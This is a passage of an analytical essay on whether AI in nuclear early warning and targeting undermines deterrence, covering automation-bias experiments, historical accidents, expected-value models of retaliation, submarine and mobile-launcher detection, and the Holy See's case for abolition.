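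Better evidence of aversion to AI advice comes from Israel. Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a replica of a real AI targeting system and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. They were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. According to the abstract in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), features that explained the AI's reasoning reduced the aversion and made people evaluate its recommendations more thoughtfully. Shereshevsky writes that more detail closed the gap entirely, but warns that this is one study with clear limitations.

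Closing the gap is good only if the AI deserves as much trust as the officers. When the AI is wrong, a detailed explanation could persuade people to dismiss a doubt that would have saved lives. Kahn and colleagues cite research finding that overly simple or hard-to-follow explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI.

Other experiments have had mixed results. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), volunteers decided whether people in briefly shown images were enemies or civilians, and a robot then gave its own answer. When the robot disagreed, they usually changed their minds, although its answers were random. The Australian Army Research Centre ran realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force and found that people may ignore an AI's data. Whether people trust the machine too much or too little seems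 to depend on the task and on who they are, so we can't assume that officers always defer to software.

### How far the results apply to nuclear command

None of these experiments tested a head of state or involved a nuclear warning. The West Point cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course marks for completing the survey, regardless of their answers. Their training may not explain the whole difference between them and the civilians, because they had enrolled at a military academy and took the survey three years later.

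The AI advisers in the aircraft experiments were wrong about half the time, whereas a good warning system would almost never be wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research that found people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This supports the worry that officers who see fewer false alarms will trust each alarm more.

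High stakes made the Israeli participants more sceptical of AI, and a president deciding whether to launch nuclear weapons faces the highest stakes. But for the participants, refusing to strike was the cautious choice, while a president who hears that missiles are on the way may think it reckless to wait. Fear of a terrible mistake could therefore lead a president either to hold back or to launch.

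Two disasters show that trained crews under that pressure can trust automated systems too much or too little. In 2003, American Patriot air defence units shot down friendly aircraft in two accidents, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute these accidents partly to a faulty automated identification system and partly to an established habit of relying on its automatic settings. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people aboard. By Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system had identified the aircraft correctly, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A rule telling crews to trust automated systems less could have helped in 2003 but would not have protected the airliner.

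### Training, or more time?

Kahn and colleagues think education can reduce automation bias, and the cadets' results partly support this. Cadets learn about AI's limits, practise working with it and expect to use it in combat. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that military units appoint an officer responsible for AI, share performance data with specialists and record the software's flaws and its users' mistakes. Nuclear warning centres could do all of this, since they have false alarms to learn from.

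Presidents get the least training. A warning officer may work hundreds of shifts, but presidents have seldom taken part in nuclear exercises, and a new one might face an alarm in the first week. Independent sensors would help an untrained leader more, because agreement between a satellite and a radar is easy to understand, but the sensors would still need time to report.

People who think the minutes were always too few, as Reagan did, can accept every result in favour of training without changing their minds, because training does not give an officer with three minutes any more time. On the figures above, an attack from a submarine close to the coast would leave no time for a decision, so training could not help. If AI freed four minutes, the president would have some time to think, but hardly enough to learn why the software had reached its conclusion, let alone telephone the other side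 and get a believable answer.

Advocates of slower procedures, such as Kimball, reply that governments chose the deadline and can drop it. The United States, Russia, Britain and France all have missile submarines that could survive an attack on their land, so they could wait for proof. The main difficulty is that the leader may not survive. Someone else would then need the authority to order retaliation, perhaps from a command post with damaged communications, and the procedures for that person need as much care as the leader's.

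Waiting would be riskier for some nuclear-armed states. Pakistan and North Korea have no large fleet of missile submarines and may fear losing most of their weapons in a first strike. To adopt slower procedures, they would have to rely on hiding or protecting missiles on land, which rivals may be getting better at finding with AI.

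## Does AI undermine nuclear deterrence?

Deterrence also depends on weapons that can survive a first strike, because they give a government time to wait for proof of an attack. In his boldest claim about AI, quoted by Catholic Culture, El-Kassis said it calls into question the "rational calculation, predictability and verification" behind deterrence. If he is right, AI weakens the main argument for keeping nuclear weapons even if it never causes an accident.

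### What an attacker has to believe

An attacker holds back as long as the probability of retaliation, p, times the damage it would do, C, is greater than the gain, G. Suppose a government values a disputed territory at 10 and its main cities at 1,000. If retaliation is 90 percent likely and would destroy those cities, the expected loss is 900, or 90 times the gain. The table shows some ways AI could change this calculation, again with invented numbers.

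| What AI does | p | C | G | p × C | Does deterrence hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90% | 1,000 | 10 | 900 | Yes |
| Finds many of the rival's hidden weapons | 50% | 1,000 | 10 | 500 | Yes |
| Finds almost all of them | 0.5% | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | No |
| Improves missile defence, which cuts the damage by 90 percent | 90% | 100 | 10 | 90 | Yes |
| Improves both the search and missile defence | 5% | 100 | 10 | 5 | No |
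| Makes the prize ten times as valuable | 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 900 | Yes |
| Wrongly tells the leader that retaliation is unlikely | 0.5% believed, 90% in fact | 1,000 | 10 | 5 believed, 900 in fact | No, by mistake |

In calm times, AI would have to change p or C enormously before an attack made sense. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) uses a similar model, in which an attacker needs a larger gain to justify striking when retaliation would do more damage or the first strike is more likely to fail.

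The chance that at least one missile launcher survives an attack is hard to reduce. If a rival has 100 launchers and the attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one independently, the chance that at least one survives is still about 63 percent. To get that below 1 percent, the attacker would need about a 99.99 percent chance of destroying each launcher.

Much smaller improvements could matter in a crisis, when a leader may think that the other side is about to attack. Suppose being hit first would mean a loss of 1,000, while striking first would reduce it to 600. The leader does better by striking if the chance of being attacked is above 60 percent. If AI found enough of the rival's weapons to reduce the loss from striking first to 200, any chance above 20 percent would be enough. The rival can do the same calculation, so each side has more reason to fear an attack when the other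 is afraid.

### Calculation

Deterrence can work even if leaders misjudge the probability of retaliation. In the first row of the table, if software understated that probability tenfold, the expected loss would still be nine times the gain. An error about whether the other side is going to attack is more dangerous, because in a crisis a leader may act on a probability of 20 or 60 percent.

The Soviet Union made this kind of error with VRYAN, an early computer program that assessed the risk of an American first strike. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) explains that Soviet officials fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggression. VRYAN's results contributed to a scare in November 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of some nuclear forces during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. Historians still disagree about how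 close this came to war. VRYAN used no machine learning, so the problem is older than modern AI. A newer system could process far more data and still be wrong for the same reason, while giving a more convincing explanation.

Software can also distort a leader's decision by omitting the option to wait, even if the leader reasons correctly about the options listed. Peters (2026), in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, still wants the Pentagon to use language models to study how conflicts escalate. Peters, who works at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, thinks that reducing human involvement in launch decisions would probably do more harm than good. In peacetime, a model might well help planners notice a path to nuclear war that they had overlooked.

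Leaders also have to estimate what the other side's software can do. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (2023) lists this as a separate risk, because leaders base their choices on the military balance and AI's effect on that balance is hard to assess. A government can count a rival's submarines fairly well, but it may have no idea whether the rival's sonar software has just become twice as good. El-Kassis is right that AI makes the calculation harder, but this doesn't always weaken deterrence, because an attacker who can't estimate p has a reason to hold back.

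### Predictability

The American economist Thomas Schelling argued that some unpredictability makes deterrence stronger. A threat to start a nuclear war over a small territory is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A state can more credibly threaten to take steps that might escalate beyond its control, which Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance". He compared this to two mountain climbers tied together. One can't credibly threaten to jump, but can pressure the other to give in by moving closer to the edge, where either might slip.

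With the numbers above, a 5 percent chance of losing cities worth 1,000 is an expected loss of 50, which is more than the territory is worth. This works only if backing down is safer than pressing on. If pressing on brings a probability p₁ of nuclear war and backing down brings p₀, the threat works when:

(p₁ − p₀) × C > G

Suppose p₁ is 5 percent and p₀ is zero. If unreliable AI adds three percentage points to both, the difference stays the same and the threat works as well as before, though everyone is in more danger. But if the software often mistakes a retreat for an attack, p₀ might rise to 4.5 percent while p₁ stays at 5. The difference is then half a percentage point, worth only 5, and the rival has little reason to back down. Schelling's argument therefore answers El-Kassis only where the risk depends on what the rival does, and an unpredictable early warning system creates risk even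 for a rival that has done nothing.

Opaque software could also make it harder for rivals to read each other's signals, a concern Payne attributes to earlier work by the researcher James Johnson. A government might move a few bombers to show resolve while keeping most at home to show restraint. If the other side's software counts only the bombers that moved, the signal of restraint is lost.

Perimeter, the Soviet system also known as Dead Hand, shows how automation can support deterrence. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once officials had switched it on, sensors for radiation, ground shaking and air pressure looked for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If they found any, the system checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it could not, it treated the leaders as dead and passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker.

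Perimeter was meant to make retaliation more certain, so it relied on predictability much more than on Schelling's chance. Killing the Soviet leadership would not have allowed an attacker to escape retaliation. Soviet leaders also had less reason to launch on an uncertain warning, because they could expect retaliation even if they waited and were killed. But the system carried a risk, since a nuclear accident combined with a communications failure might have looked like an attack. The Soviet Union also kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have deterred an attacker that didn't know about it.

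A state can make retaliation likely after its leaders have died without automating it. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens after concluding that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country. This arrangement combines a protected force with an element of chance, because a rival doesn't know what the letter orders.

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes nuclear threats more believable. They asked British members of parliament and two samples of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and was warning NATO countries not to help Estonia in certain ways. Some read a vague threat, some an explicit nuclear threat, and some an explicit threat backed by an automated launch system. Both explicit threats were more credible than the vague one. All three samples gave some evidence that automation made an explicit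 threat more credible or more effective, but the results were inconsistent.

The experiment tested a threat made by an invader, not one made to prevent an invasion, and answering a survey is very different from facing Russia. Even so, the results give some support to the idea that reducing human control can strengthen a threat, contrary to what El-Kassis expects. They also give governments a motive to do what he fears. Members of the public, but not the politicians, thought the automated system more likely to cause an accident. Yet members of the public who read about automation wanted more military spending and were less willing to support nuclear disarmament, compared with those who read the vague threat. Fear of AI in nuclear weapons therefore won't necessarily win support for the ban treaty.

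### Verification

Arms control needs verification more than deterrence does, since the United States and the Soviet Union deterred each other for decades before inspectors first visited their missile bases in 1988. Deterrence works best when a rival knows that the weapons exist but not exactly where they are. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, point out that better satellites make it easier to count weapons and check compliance with a treaty, which makes a surprise less likely, but also make it easier to find the weapons and attack them.

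Software is much harder to verify than missiles. A silo takes months or years to build, in view of satellites, while an engineer can replace a program overnight. If China let American inspectors examine its early warning software, they could record a digital fingerprint of the file and check later that it hadn't changed, but they couldn't be sure that the bunker was running that file or predict what the software would do in a war. They might also learn how to fool it, which is a good reason for China to refuse.

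El-Kassis's point about verification is therefore a stronger argument against treaties on AI than against deterrence. It is less of a problem for abolition, because a state without nuclear weapons has no launch software to inspect. Inspectors would have to look for hidden warheads and warhead factories, and AI could help find the factories by searching satellite images.

### Can AI find missile submarines?

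The most serious technical threat to deterrence comes from outside nuclear command. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that a state could escape retaliation by destroying all of a rival's weapons, disabling its command system or stopping its missiles in flight. They think AI could help with each but is unlikely to make a disarming attack reliable. Submarines are the hardest part, because a single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing one could be disastrous.

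Seawater blocks radar and most light, so navies search for submarines mainly by listening. AI could pick out faint sounds from background noise, or combine sonar with magnetic readings and satellite images. *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"* (Sanchez, 2026) reviews the main technologies and finds that only AI applied to passive sonar, which listens without sending out a signal, can improve detection. Sanchez expects gradual improvements and considers a threat to missile submarines highly unlikely in the coming decades. His earlier talk, *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, explained that quantum sensors don't solve the problems that now limit detection, and that satellites and lasers would need implausibly large advances.

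Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reaches a similar conclusion for the next 20 years and beyond. He argues that the same technology protects submarines, and that sensors and underwater drones are easier to install near home than in distant oceans. The United States also had fewer attack submarines to hunt with in 2022 (about 50) than in 1985 (96).

But the danger is greater for some countries than for others. American missile submarines can hide in tens of millions of square kilometres of ocean, according to Stefanick, while Russian and Chinese ones are easier to detect and stay closer to home, where other forces can protect them. According to one summary of Sanchez's study, its reassuring conclusion applies only to submarine fleets that are "currently survivable".

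*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) makes the most detailed recent argument on the other side. Pimpale thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military equipment by a factor of ten, because much of that cost is design, testing and paperwork. A country with a large lead in AI could then afford thousands of radar and laser satellites to find submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and interceptors in orbit to stop any missiles that escaped. If the price of an interceptor fell from $10 million to $100,000, it would cost less than a $1 million missile, and an opponent could no longer overcome the defence by building more missiles.

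Cheaper satellites would make it easier to search the whole ocean, but Pimpale's case also depends on whether they could detect submarines. He cites research showing that radar can sometimes detect the wake of a moving submarine. Fetter and Sankaran calculate that a shallow, fast submarine makes waves of 10 to 20 centimetres, which radar might detect if operators already knew where to look. A submarine moving at 5 knots at a depth of 100 metres makes no detectable waves, and missile submarines usually patrol slowly. The lasers Pimpale describes could detect a stationary submarine within 200 metres of the surface in clear weather, but Sanchez doubts that they could do this well enough to matter.

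Decades-long forecasts deserve some caution because AI is speeding up research. AI could quickly improve the software that analyses sonar recordings, but laying sensors across an ocean would take much longer, and rivals would notice.

### Mobile launchers

Pimpale's argument about cost is stronger for missile launchers that move by road, because radar satellites can detect trucks. In 2007 American budget analysts estimated that a military system of 21 such satellites would cost $33 billion to $46 billion to design and build. Small commercial radar satellites now cost $5 million to $10 million each. Each covers roughly a hundredth as much ground as a satellite in the older design, but Fetter and Sankaran think that hundreds or thousands of them could watch the earth's surface persistently. Machine learning could then search the images, which would be too numerous for human analysts.

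The defender has cheap ways to respond. Winter-Levy and Lalwani mention netting over roads, decoys and faster trucks. In the 1980s the Soviet Union worked on a mobile missile that looked like an ordinary lorry and would have been indistinguishable in satellite images from hundreds of thousands of real ones. An attacker also wouldn't know whether its software could overcome these measures, because the defender can hold some of them back until a war.

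Even a launcher that has been found can drive away during the 20 to 40 minutes a long-range missile takes to arrive. The attacker would have to bombard everywhere it could have gone. Fetter and Sankaran estimate that this would take up to a dozen warheads if the launcher had to stay on one road, and at least several dozen if it could use several roads or drive off-road. Attacking 100 launchers with 36 warheads each would take 3,600 warheads, more than twice what New START allowed the United States to deploy. The attacker would need far fewer if warheads could be redirected in flight, but the United States has avoided such warheads because an enemy might interfere with the signal.

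Recent wars suggest that a military can find some of an enemy's launchers but not all of them. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?* reports that Israel claimed to have destroyed 120 Iranian missile launchers in 2025, about a third of the prewar force. Israel had spent years infiltrating Iran's military and had smuggled drones into the country. This was a great success in a conventional war, but the same result against a nuclear-armed state would have left about two-thirds of its launchers able to retaliate.

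CSIS, an American think tank, is more worried about China. It calculates that an American attack in the 2030s could leave China with at most 22 mobile launchers and fewer than 30 working warheads, even if Chinese forces were on high alert. Each warhead would be nearly 30 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, so 30 could still destroy many American cities, but an improved missile shield might be designed to stop that many. The estimate depends on assumptions about how easily the United States would detect Chinese launchers. AI would add to a vulnerability that already exists, largely because of China's own choices, such as relying on silos and noisy submarines, and the accuracy of American weapons.

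An attacker could test its software on old recordings, but it couldn't rehearse tracking and attacking every submarine and launcher at once without starting the war. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that reported the locations of all of China's nuclear weapons with complete certainty. Most would probably have doubts, and a small doubt is enough to deter an attack.

Even a small doubt can also alarm the defender. If China thought an American attack might succeed, even if it didn't expect it to, it could put more missiles on alert or prepare to launch them on warning. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes how better surveillance could lead to "hair-trigger alert", with governments having to take increasingly ambiguous signs of an attack seriously. Pimpale expects some of these reactions even before anyone builds the systems he describes. Defenders may also feel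 they have to act early because replacing weapons is slow. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) notes that the United States began building its newest missile submarine in 2020 and plans to finish it in 2031, and that even modest changes to warheads usually take a decade.

AI therefore seems more likely to damage deterrence by making defenders nervous than by giving attackers a reliable way to win. That supports a weaker version of El-Kassis's claim, that deterrence would still make a deliberate attack irrational but would become more dangerous in a crisis.

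### From fragile deterrence to disarmament

Even if AI makes deterrence fragile, it doesn't follow that states should abolish nuclear weapons. They could remove the AI, or make their weapons easier to protect. Shanahan cites the 2024 American–Chinese statement on human control as evidence of a growing consensus. The statement shows that governments can accept at least a political limit on AI without disarming.

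Removing AI from nuclear command would solve only part of the problem. A state can decide what software its own officers use, but it can't stop a rival from using AI to look for its submarines. Pimpale suggests a treaty that could limit surveillance satellites, interceptors or the computing power used for military research, but admits that the leading country would have little reason to sign. Abolition faces the same difficulty, and would require that country to give up even more.

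The Holy See's argument from AI supports abolition only if lesser measures can't keep deterrence safe for long and a world without nuclear weapons would be safer than one with those measures. Catholic Culture's *Vatican diplomat calls for total elimination of nuclear weapons* quotes the diplomat's October 2026 statement of the first claim, that elimination is the "only lasting response" to nuclear dangers. There is some evidence for this, since governments can drop their pledges and nobody can inspect the software. Supporting the second claim would require weighing the risk that a state would hide some warheads or rebuild them in a crisis, which El-Kassis's reported remarks don't do.

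His phrase "inherent fragility" could support the first premise. If deterrence was fragile before AI, removing AI would only return the world to an earlier danger. Evidence that deterrence was always fragile has to come from the false alarms and crises of the Cold War rather than from research on AI, and defenders can answer that deterrence survived them.

The Holy See can argue for abolition on moral grounds without either premise, because it condemns threatening to use nuclear weapons however well deterrence works. But for someone who rejects that moral argument, the strategic argument still provides no reason to prefer abolition to removing the AI.

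John Paul II's older, conditional acceptance of deterrence connects the two arguments better. It was meant to be temporary, so governments have to keep justifying their reliance on deterrence. New doubts about its safety make this harder, even if nobody can prove that deterrence will fail. A government that accepted this reasoning could remove AI from launch decisions immediately, but it would still have a duty to negotiate nuclear disarmament.
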